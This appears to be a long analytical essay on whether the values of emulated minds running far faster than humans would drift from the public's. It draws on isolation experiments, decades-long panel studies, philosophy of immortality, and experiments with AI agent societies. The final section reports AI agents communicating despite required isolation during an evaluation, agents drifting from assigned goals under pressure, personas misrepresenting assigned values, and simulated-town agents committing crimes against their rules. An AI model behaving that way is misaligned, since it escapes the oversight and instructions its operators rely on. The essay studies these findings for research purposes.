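Sandal and colleagues expected the crew to grow more alike and see less tension in their differences. Instead, the men tended to see one another's values as increasingly different, and they attributed more tension to differences over pleasure, tradition and benevolence. The increase came mainly in the last 35 days, when the organizers let them plan more of their own work and introduced a 20-minute communication delay each way. Most of the crew welcomed the change, and several described the reduced contact as a relief.

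This seems to conflict with SIRIUS-19, where crew members felt closer over time. The two studies used different questions, and each had only six participants. More importantly for divergence, neither compared the crew's values with those of people outside. A crew's values could drift from the public's or stay close to them whether or not its members became more united.

Sandal also gave the values questionnaire to the 520-day crew, as she describes in *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*. She and Bye analysed how differences in values related to that crew's relationships in *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (2015). The samples are small even when researchers combine missions. *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions*, by Sandal, Smith and colleagues, combines both Moscow crews with 12 cosmonauts from the International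 Space Station, for a total of 24 people.

The organizers also choose crews for their stability. Supolkina and colleagues note that selection makes very anxious people unlikely to take part, and none of the SIRIUS crew scored high on anxiety. Volunteers know that researchers are watching them, that they can leave, and roughly when they will go home. All of this probably makes them change less than people who expected to stay for decades. But Ma, Sandal and colleagues suggest in *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* that confinement is a major life event that may make people reconsider their values. If so, much of the change might come early, and multiplying a few months' change by a thousand would be a mistake.

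### The beginnings of an accent

Accents are easier to measure than values, and people rarely choose to change them. For *Phonetic change in an Antarctic winter* (2019), Harrington, Gubian and colleagues recorded 11 of the 26 people who spent the winter of 2018 at a British Antarctic station. Eight were from England, one was from the United States, one was a native speaker of German, and one was a native speaker of Icelandic. Each read the same list of words aloud once before leaving and four times in Antarctica, about six weeks apart.

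After a few months the group pronounced the vowel in "flow" with the tongue slightly further forward. On three of the four vowels studied, the people whose pronunciation had been furthest from the group's average at the start tended to move furthest towards it. Harrington told ZME Science that the changes were too small for anyone to hear.

The team also built a computer model with one simulated speaker for each person, using only the recordings from before the trip. In each of 5,000 conversations, one simulated speaker said a word and another stored what it heard, replacing an older memory of the same word. The model did not include friendship, status or group loyalty, but it predicted the direction of the changes better than chance. It greatly exaggerated the size of two changes, perhaps because it was predicting the effects of a longer stay.

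The study gives some support to the idea that people can develop shared habits without deciding to. The shift in the pronunciation of "flow" was not simply a compromise between the accents people had brought with them. A group of fast minds might similarly develop a shared attitude that wasn't the average of its founders' attitudes.

The evidence is fragile, however. Harrington and colleagues warn that two speakers, the German and the American, strongly influenced the results, and the German may have been getting better at English. Chance could also explain part of the movement towards the average, because someone whose single recording before the trip happened to be unusual would seem more typical later, even if their accent hadn't changed.

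### Planted traditions

Experimenters can simulate generations in a laboratory group by replacing its members one at a time. In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell did this using an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room appears to move. People judging alone estimated that it moved about 4 inches. In one version, the experimenters placed one participant with three confederates, who reported 15 or 16 inches. They then replaced the confederates one by one with new participants, and afterwards replaced the longest-standing members in the same way.

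The exaggerated estimates influenced the newcomers, who passed them on, so the tradition lasted through several more replacements after the confederates had left. But each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people they had learned from, and the estimates gradually fell back towards what people reported without any influence.

In *Norm change over subject generations* (1976), MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted tradition had been too strange to last. They repeated the experiment with high school students and two planted norms, centred on 12 and 18 inches, and let the confederates vary their answers more. The table gives the average estimate in inches. In the groups with a planted norm, generation 1 is the first with no confederates left.

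| Generation | No planted norm | Norm of 12 inches | Norm of 18 inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

The more extreme norm collapsed faster. Uninfluenced groups ended up with estimates of 4.6 inches, and the extreme norm lost half of its excess over that figure within three replacements, while the moderate norm took seven. If the longest-serving member always left first, nobody in the fourth generation had ever met a confederate. Yet 72% of that generation's estimates in the moderate groups were still within the planted range, compared with 5% in the extreme groups.

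These results suggest that people's own perception can act as an anchor, like the one that sharply limited drift in the random-walk calculation. It pulled each newcomer back a little, even without contact with outsiders. Emulations might have similar anchors on some questions.

Many values may have no such anchor. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which groups of three played a number game. Each player silently chose a number, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. Some groups started with a complicated procedure, and their successors had replaced it with an easier one by the fourth generation. Other groups started with an easy procedure, and their successors kept it for all 11 generations, although several other procedures would have worked just as well. If a community of fast minds had several equally workable customs to choose from, the founders'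 choice might last indefinitely.

What seems natural depends on the circumstances, so an anchor can also pull fast minds away from the public. MacNeil and Sherif give the example of American soldiers who, before the Second World War, had to address an officer in the third person, asking whether "the lieutenant" wanted his coffee. After a year of war the custom had almost disappeared. By then the army was full of civilians, and it made no sense to them. The change Hanson expects in emulations' attitude to ending short-lived copies would be of this kind.

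The illusion is a poor stand-in for a serious moral question, since people have little reason to care how far a light moves. MacNeil and Sherif acknowledge this, and note that political and religious attitudes can persist for generations after circumstances have changed. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) uses material closer to morality, such as a statement to its first participants that purple berries are poisonous to imaginary creatures called Glerks. The study reports that new norms can emerge from such material as each of four generations learns from the one before, so a community can acquire a rule that nobody intended to create.

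### Conventions without a leader

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) showed pairs of people a picture of a face and had each person suggest a name for it. Players earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *The name game*, 2015). They didn't know what names the rest of the population used and had no incentive to match them. Yet shared names emerged without anyone organizing them, even in a population of almost 100. Whether one name spread to everybody depended on who played with whom. Researchers have since tried the same game with language models.

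The experiment shows that a new community can settle its own conventions quickly without an authority to impose them. But the players wanted only to agree, and any name would do, whereas people who disagree about animal suffering usually care which answer is agreed on. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* presents a mathematical model of opinions in which local coordination does not produce a shared opinion without help from institutions. It also warns against comparing experiments on words too freely with those on drawings or opinions.

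Groups that settle their conventions separately need not end up with different ones. *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) reports that individuals vary widely in how they sort unfamiliar things into categories, but that large groups working separately arrived at similar categories. This suggests that a large society of fast minds might stay closer to ordinary ways of classifying the world than a small team would. The result is weaker evidence about values, because two societies can agree about which animals count as pets and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat them.

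## How far one person's values move over decades and centuries

The Mars-500 crew spent 17 months in isolation. At *k* = 1,000, a fast mind lives through 17 months in about half a day and a century in 37 days. For periods longer than 17 months, the best evidence comes from panel studies, in which researchers question the same people again years or decades later. Most of these people lived in ordinary society, so the studies measure how far people change without the isolation that fast minds might face.

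### Two measures of change

Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It is close to 1 if people keep their places relative to one another, and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. Average change is the difference between the group's mean scores on those occasions. Suppose a team of ten emulations all come to care less about privacy, by the same amount. Their rank-order stability is perfect, but the team has moved away from the public. If five of them come to care more and five less, the average may stay the same while every member changes. A public represented by a large team would worry mainly about the average, while someone represented by a single copy of herself would worry about both.

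The longest records concern personality traits, which are habitual ways of thinking, feeling and acting that only partly overlap with values. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) combined studies published since 2005, covering 178,503 people for rank-order stability (how consistently people keep their position relative to others) and 242,542 for average change. Rank-order stability rose through childhood and adolescence and levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further rise after age 25. On average, people became more mature, and their emotional stability kept increasing across the life span.

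### From age 14 to age 77

In 1950, Scottish teachers rated about 1,200 children born in 1936 on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up with 174 of them 63 years later. They rated themselves on the same six characteristics, and someone who knew them well also rated most of them. The table shows the results alongside those of three earlier studies that the paper cites.

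| Who took part | Years between measurements | Correlations for different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Scots, from 14 to 77 | 63 | −0.14 to 0.12 |
| Hawaiians, from primary school to midlife | about 40 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Harvard graduates, from 22 to 67 | 45 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| American men, from middle age to old age | 30 | 0.28 to 0.74 |

The highest Scottish correlation was 0.12, for stability of moods, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.27. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the 14-year-olds' characters predicted almost nothing about what they were like in old age.

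Crude measurement must explain some of this. Each characteristic was a single rating on a five-point scale, and the teachers tended to give cleverer pupils higher ratings. Even at 77, people's ratings of themselves correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings by friends and relatives. When Harris and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for differences between types of rater, the estimate rose to 0.26 for stability of moods (interval 0.02 to 0.50) and 0.22 for conscientiousness (−0.01 to 0.45). The other four characteristics still showed no clear stability. The people who survived and agreed to take part had also been unusually intelligent and dependable children, which narrowed the range of scores and may have lowered the correlations.

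An emulation of an adult would skip the years in which people change most. So the 30-year study of middle-aged men is a better guide to emulations than the Scottish study, although only 99 of the original 281 middle-aged men completed the second test.

### Panels that measure values

Few long panel studies measure values. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier studies that take a true lifespan approach to adults. One of them, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), followed 242 highly educated German peace activists and sympathizers from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. Every three and a half years, the participants rated the importance of ten kinds of value from Schwartz's theory, which Sandal also used with the Mars-500 crews.

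Even peace activists came to care more about social order, politeness and respect for tradition. Their average score on these conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8, an increase of about two-fifths of a standard deviation. Their concern for other people and the environment rose by 0.2 points, and the importance they placed on success and power fell by 0.2. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered. In a representative German panel of 19,566 people, which used different questions, the trends were similar except that openness fell overall.

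These shifts are small, but they cannot simply be extrapolated, because if the activists' conservation score kept rising at the same rate, it would reach the top of the scale after about another century.

The activists' rank-order stability between one survey and the next ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, averaging about 0.6. If the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 were all due to lasting change at a steady pace, the correlation over the five intervals from 1999 to 2017 would be 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. But Smallenbroek and colleagues also report that 55% to 58% of the variation was between people rather than within one person's answers over time. That share is roughly the average correlation between any two surveys, including those far apart, so correlations can't have fallen much as the interval grew. Most of the apparent change over three and a half years was probably noise, such as a passing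 mood or a different reading of the word "power".

A rough estimate from these figures, which isn't in the paper, is that true scores correlate at about 0.98 from one year to the next. Given the statistical uncertainty in the 55% to 58% range, anything from 0.97 to 0.995 is plausible. Where the correlation falls in that range hardly matters over a decade but makes an enormous difference over a century.

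Adults' values may also change for reasons that would not apply to emulations. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen et al., 2022), a 12-year study of Dutch adults, lists three causes that Schwartz suggested: society-wide events such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and personal events such as parenthood and retirement. At *k* = 1,000, a two-year recession would last 2,000 subjective years, and an emulation's body would decline only if someone programmed it to. Emulations would have new experiences instead, such as meeting a copy of themselves that had lived differently for fifty years.

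### Whether people foresee their own changes

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, participants described their present personality, then filled in the questionnaire again as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers compared how people of different ages described the same decade of life. For instance, 40-year-olds remembered changing more since age 30 than 30-year-olds expected to change by age 40. The researchers found the same pattern for values. In another study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said they would pay only $80 to now see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

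The 40-year-olds might have remembered more change than occurred. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a panel study that had measured Americans' personalities twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were about as large as the remembered ones. But measurement errors on the two occasions make people seem to have changed more than they did, so the remembered changes could match the measured ones and still be too large.

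Another objection is that, for statistical reasons, a small predicted change is not always a mistake. Suppose someone knows that her interest in religion will rise or fall by two points, but has no idea which. Her best single forecast is no change, although she is certain to change. This objection is weaker when people answer a direct question about how much change they expect.

For *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans to rate how much various things change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought the five main personality traits changed less than nearly everything else on the list. But in eight panels with 166,971 people, the traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more.

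People probably think character is more fixed than it is, though the evidence that they misjudge how much they themselves will change is weaker than the headline result of 2013 suggests. A volunteer for emulation may sincerely promise to want the same things after a subjective century, but her promise is poor evidence that she will.

### Extrapolating to centuries

The simplest model of long-term change has one number, *a*, the correlation between people's true scores in one year and the next. If *a* is the same every year and nothing about a person is permanent, the correlation with the starting point after *t* years is

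*aᵗ*.

| Correlation from one year to the next | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.13 | under 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | under 0.01 |
| 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

All of these rates are plausible for personality. In *Personality over time* (2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack got 0.96 by pooling some small early studies. Estimates from other data are above 0.99 after correction for measurement error.

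Suppose a representative starts one standard deviation above average in concern for animals. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.99, she would be expected to be 0.37 of a standard deviation above average after a century, and after five centuries her original score would be almost useless for predicting her views. Her values would still be within the normal human range under this model, which assumes that the spread of values in the population stays the same. She would differ from her original about as much as a randomly chosen stranger does. The assumption is reasonable for people in ordinary society, but among fast minds the average itself might drift, as in the random-walk model of a group.

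The other possibility is that part of a person is permanent. If that part accounts for a share *p* of the differences between people, and the rest fades as before, the correlation after *t* years is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *aᵗ*.

A mind's correlation with its original falls at first and then levels off at *p*, the share of variation that is permanent. *Open SOEP* (2019), from the same blog, describes a meta-analysis by Anusic and Schimmack which suggests that about 70% of the reliable variation in personality is permanent. If that were also true of values, the correlation would never fall below 0.7.

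"Permanent" may be too strong, since it covers anything that stayed the same during the study. Genes are an obvious candidate for such a constant influence, because they affect a living brain throughout life. An emulation has no working genes, so its designers would have to build the genes' influence into the rules by which it changes. A stable environment could also make a temporary trait look permanent. In a comment on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a reader doubts that even one person's values always settle at a single point, and guesses that the outcome depends on the environment. If so, two copies of the same person could end up with different values.

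### Why sixty years of data would not decide

The two models make very different predictions for 500 years from now, but their predictions within a human lifetime are hard to tell apart. In the first model below, nothing is permanent, and true scores have a correlation of 0.99 from one year to the next. In the second, 30% of the variation in true scores is permanent and the rest fades faster, with a year-to-year correlation of 0.983. Questionnaires are imperfect, so the correlation researchers observe is the true one multiplied by the questionnaire's reliability (the share of variation in its scores that isn't error). The reliability is 0.80 in the first model and 0.82 in the second.

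| Years since the first interview | Observed correlation if nothing is permanent | Observed correlation if 30% is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Between year 10 and year 60, the predictions never differ by more than about 0.01. With 174 participants, as in the Scottish study, the margin of error at 60 years would be about ±0.12. Researchers would need roughly 14,000 people still answering after six decades to make the margin as small as the gap between the predictions. They would also have to rule out every other combination of reliability, permanence and fading that gives similar numbers.

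Frequent interviews would help to separate error from real change, but *Open SOEP* warns that even three interviews are too few to separate permanent change from change that fades. No interview schedule can show what happens to a person at age 300. The model that fits best at 60 years might fail at 150, perhaps because a mind has by then lost some of its ability to change.

### Minds that grow inflexible

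Hanson expects emulations to retire within a few subjective centuries because, he argues, a brain becomes inflexible as it gains experience of particular environments, as other complex adaptive systems do. In a large computer program, for example, even a small change can break something else after decades of patches. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he gives a shorter estimate of perhaps one subjective century for a useful career.

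The human data do not show character becoming steadily more fixed over the decades. If it did, we might expect rank-order stability to keep rising with age, but Bleidorn and colleagues found that it stops rising at about 25. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) note in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* that several studies had suggested a peak in midlife followed by a decline in old age, while others did not find this pattern.

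Hanson's claim is mainly about competing for jobs, and a mind that can no longer learn a new job does not necessarily have stable values. Someone with dementia may be unable to learn to use a new phone and yet become cruel after a lifetime of kindness. A surgeon who has retrained three times may have kept the same religious faith throughout. An inflexible mind might therefore be a less reliable representative than a flexible one.

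If inflexibility did extend to values, its effect would depend on when it set in. A mind that became rigid soon after emulation would roughly keep its original values, and at high *k* the public's values would hardly change before the work was finished. If the mind became rigid only after two subjective centuries, it might already have values that its principals disliked, and they would have difficulty persuading it to change them.

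Human studies can't show whether experience alone makes a mind rigid, because people gain experience and grow old at the same time. An emulation could have three centuries of experience in a brain that never loses a cell. The nearest evidence comes from artificial neural networks, which don't age either. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession. Some networks got worse at learning new tasks until they did about as well as a far simpler system. Resetting a few little-used units at a time prevented the decline. This supports Hanson's view that long experience alone can reduce flexibility, though these networks differ greatly from brains. It also suggests a way to keep emulations flexible, but nobody knows whether resetting their little-used neurons would erase old skills or loyalties.

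Hanson expects most working emulations to be subjectively 50 or older. He thinks that, compared with younger people, they would prefer peace to excitement, form stronger attachments, lie less, and be more trusting and conscientious. These qualities would be attractive in a representative. But if they come partly from bodily ageing, an emulation whose brain stayed at a biological age of 30 might never develop them.

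### Memory over several centuries

A brain probably wouldn't run out of space for memories in a few centuries. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated from memory experiments that people retain about a billion bits of information over a lifetime. If each of a brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses stored just one bit, the brain would have room for 170,000 lifetimes. This overstates the capacity, because a brain stores many memories in the same synapses and new learning can disturb old memories long before the space is full.

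Values may survive the loss of memories, though. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 relatives of people with one of three degenerative diseases. Changes in a patient's moral character best predicted whether relatives felt the patient had become a different person, while memory loss had little effect. A fast mind that had forgotten its childhood might still seem like the same person to its friends if it remained honest and kind.

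### The Makropulos case

Some philosophers have argued that a very long life must go wrong whether or not a person's character changes. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discusses a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who takes an elixir of life and remains 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and cold, sees no difference between singing and silence, and finally refuses another dose. Williams's argument runs roughly as follows:

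1. People have reason to go on living because of desires that don't merely assume they will be alive, such as wanting to finish a book or raise a child. He calls these categorical desires.
2. If a person's character stays fixed, then everything that could happen to someone with that character, and matter to them, will eventually have happened. The desires run out and boredom follows.
3. If the character changes enough to prevent boredom, the later person's life may have no connection with the aims that made the earlier person want to survive.
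4. So an endless life is either unbearable or not what the person wanted.

At *k* = 1,000, 300 subjective years pass in under four calendar months. After that long, a representative in Makropulos's condition might have exactly the values she started with but no longer care enough to do the work, while one whose character had changed might work enthusiastically for something else.

The second step is the weakest. In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures that people exhaust, such as climbing a mountain once to prove they can, from pleasures they can repeat indefinitely. Someone who leaves enough time between good meals, concerts and evenings with friends need not tire of them. Donald Bruckner adds in *Against the Tedium of Immortality* (2012) that people forget, that their desires return after a break, and that others keep inventing new things to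 do. Fischer also objects to the third step, because people welcome gradual changes of character in an ordinary life if those changes come about through experience and reflection.

These replies persuasively counter the claim that boredom is inevitable. They are less reassuring to principals, because forgetting and gradual change would keep a fast mind interested by making it less like the person the principals chose.

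Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that many human values depend on limited time. On his view, a decision to spend ten years on a career or a marriage is serious because people have only a few such decades. An emulation that expected to live for thousands of years might think a broken promise or a wasted decade mattered little, even if its memory and reasoning were sound. If he is right, principals could reduce this effect by giving each representative a limited subjective life.

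### Lewis's Methuselah

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), David Lewis supposes that the biblical Methuselah, who lived to 969, gradually loses connection with his earlier self. New memories crowd out old ones, so at 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20. By 220, the opinions and character he had at 90 have almost vanished. He learns not to set goals too far ahead, because he will stop caring about them.

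Lewis holds that a person is a series of momentary stages linked by memory, character and intention, with every stage closely enough connected to every other. He arbitrarily picks 137 years as the limit beyond which the connections are too weak, so Methuselah at 100 and at 300 are different people. Because any stretch of 137 years counts as a person, many overlapping people share his body at any moment. A fast mind at *k* = 1,000 would reach Lewis's limit in 50 calendar days.

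Lewis made up these numbers to test a definition, so they aren't a forecast. They imply faster change than some panel-study estimates. If the correlation between a mind's current and original values were multiplied by 0.99 each year, it would still be about 0.25 after 137 years. It would be much higher if a large part of those values were permanent.

A common reply is that identity needs only an unbroken chain of strong connections. Methuselah at 300 is strongly connected to Methuselah at 299, who is strongly connected to Methuselah at 298, and so on back to his childhood. On this view he remains one person for 969 years however much he changes, even if no single trait lasts the whole time.

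The reply would matter to a court deciding whether a 500-year-old emulation was bound by a contract it had signed at 40, but it would not help people who wanted to know whether the emulation still shared their aims. An unbroken chain can lead from almost any set of values to almost any other. Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian who fears losing his ideals in middle age illustrates this within a normal lifetime.

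## Societies of AI agents

Panel studies follow people one at a time, so they can't show what happens when many fast minds spend most of their time with each other. The nearest existing case is a group of AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to decide what to do next, such as sending a message or buying shares. These models learned to write from human text, so agents start with human language and many human opinions. A group of them can exchange thousands of messages in one working day. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated during an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026)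 dates the incident to 7–13 July, so a large group of agents can begin acting together within days.

### Conventions among identical agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a version of the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had tried with people. In each round, two agents picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but the prompt described a game with a single partner and didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group of 24.

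With three of the four language models, the whole group was using the same letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than chance would explain. In the simplest version, agents chose between Q and M. On their first move, agents running on the model Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is too close to even to count as a preference. Yet groups of these agents tended to settle on M.

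The reason was how the agents reacted to failure. An agent whose letter had just matched almost always kept it, and after a first failure it almost always switched to its partner's letter. After two failures in a row, agents that had just played Q against M switched to M 85% of the time, while those that had just played M against Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and later matches reinforced its lead.

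Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge among individually unbiased agents. The agents' first moves were unbiased, but they all reacted to repeated failure in the same lopsided way, and a tester could have found this by showing one agent an invented history. The result is still a reason to be wary of relying on interviews. A hundred emulations copied from one person might share a slight tendency to give way on privacy after an argument. Asking their opinions on the first day wouldn't reveal this tendency, and it would push them all in the same direction. Among a hundred different people, such quirks might partly cancel out. The experiment didn't test this, because every group ran on a single model.

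Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. One model's groups abandoned their weaker letter even without the added agents. Comparable experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. This range is too wide to give a usable estimate for emulations, and the agents had no reason to care which letter won.

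### Goals that slip during long tasks

A representative has to keep an assigned goal while other people argue for different ones. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can do this by making them portfolio managers at an imaginary investment firm. The prompt gave each agent a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and stakeholder emails in favor of a competing goal, such as profit.

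An agent's drift score was the share of its budget it invested in suitable stocks when nothing distracted it, minus the share it invested in them under pressure. An agent that went from 80% to 60% scored 0.2, and the maximum score was 1.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was to make profits. Drift fell sharply when the prompt told the agent to ignore the competing goal completely. Some of the drift may have been reasonable deference, since a human manager would also listen to emails from the firm's stakeholders.

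A second test examined whether agents come to treat a means as an end. They had to make money for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of trading for profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after 16. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable shares they already owned than to buy new unsuitable ones.

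Experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest that agents drift mainly because they continue whatever pattern they find in their own record, rather than because the original instruction has become too distant. When the researchers filled the gap after the instruction with a single repeated word instead of trading, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, agents that had seen more nonsense had more trouble returning to their task. However, most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

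Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model they tested except the old GPT-4o mini. They then let newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others worked out the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. An agent that keeps its goal when it starts from scratch may therefore lose it when it continues another agent's work.

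### Agents with assigned values

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based 1,238 personas on participants in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular values. The other runs from concern with survival and security to concern with self-expression. The personas held 3,895 conversations, about six each, on subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and kept notes on how each conversation affected their views.

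Another AI model judged which values the personas expressed. The table gives the results under the stricter of two scoring rules. The last column shows the share of personas that ended up both traditional and focused on survival, a combination that Atif and colleagues had assigned to only 10% of them.

| Language model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Drifted later | Traditional and survival-focused at the end |
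|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 1.9% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 3.9% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32% | 6.4% | 39% |

Most personas misrepresented their assigned values from the first conversations, and few changed much afterwards. Measuring only drift would therefore have made them look faithful to those values. Personas with a persuasive style were especially likely to express the wrong values, perhaps because winning the argument took priority over staying in character.

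This failure resembles an error in scanning a person more than a change in that person's values, and an accurate emulation wouldn't have it. Like the language model trained on a diary, these models had only a partial record of each person and made up the rest.

Values can also spread from one agent to another. *ValueFlow* (2026) tracked 56 human values and found that prompts describing an agent as open-minded generally made it easier to influence, but much more for some values than for others. If emulations were similar, contact with ordinary people might keep their values close to the public's on some questions but have little effect on other questions.

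### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each run by ten AI agents for 15 days. The towns differed only in the language models that controlled the agents. The agents had lasting memories, could vote on laws, and died if they ran out of energy. Rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents were able to commit all three. The crime counts come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account.

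| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

All the agents in the Grok town died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but neglected to keep themselves alive. In the Claude town, 98% of votes on proposals were in favour. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign that voting is a formality. Ten agents running on one model may agree too easily to check each other, which would also be a problem for a parliament of copies.

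The mixed town is the most relevant to divergence. Claude agents committed crimes there, although they had committed none among themselves. They may have been retaliating, or copying what they saw around them. Either way, their behavior among themselves didn't predict their behavior around other agents. The figures come from one run of each town, chosen as representative. The company reports that repeated runs were similar overall, though the exact numbers varied.

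Agents may also come to interact with fewer partners over time. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), nearly all the agents were in contact during the first hours, but after 65 hours most of the lasting contact was between a few pairs. Repeating the experiment produced the same kind of network. Even if communication were easy, fast minds could likewise lose touch with ordinary people because they prefer a few familiar partners.

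### Moltbook

The largest agent society so far is Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and vote and humans are only supposed to watch. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports the site's claim of more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, analysed 100 days of posts by about 179,000 agents, concentrating on 42 topic-specific forums. Between week 5 and week 22, the average difference between two forums' vocabularies grew by about a third, but long-term agents hardly changed how they wrote. The forums grew apart because newcomers joined the ones that already suited them, and because agents that wrote like the rest of their forum stayed active for longer. Posts typical of their forum also tended to get more votes.

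This is selection rather than adaptation, much as the Amish stay committed partly because dissenters leave. But these agents had little capacity to adapt, because fixed prompts largely determined their personalities and they apparently had no long-term memory of their own lives. The study therefore can't show whether selection would outweigh adaptation among emulations, who would remember everything that had happened to them.

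Other studies disagree about whether Moltbook's agents influence each other at all. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes "interaction without influence", in which agents ignored feedback and no lasting leaders emerged. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents shift towards the kinds of post that attract votes.

People produced some of the activity on Moltbook. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with the right access key could post as an agent, and several of the screenshots behind news stories about AI consciousness came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave when people leave them alone.

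### What could carry over to emulated people

Most of these agents run on language models whose weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, normally stay fixed after training. Such an agent changes only through the earlier messages or notes in its prompt, and deleting those restores the original. An emulation would learn as a person does, because its brain would change with every experience. So the low drift among Atif's personas and the steadiness of Moltbook's long-standing members are no reason to expect emulations to be stable.

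The experiments were also short in subjective terms. Arike's longest tests involved about 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), or roughly 75,000 English words. A person could read that much in about five hours, which is 18 seconds of ordinary time at *k* = 1,000. Longer records are starting to accumulate. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, where agents with memory files and their own computers have shared a group chat for over a year. Asking such agents the same questions about values every month would provide better evidence than any existing study.

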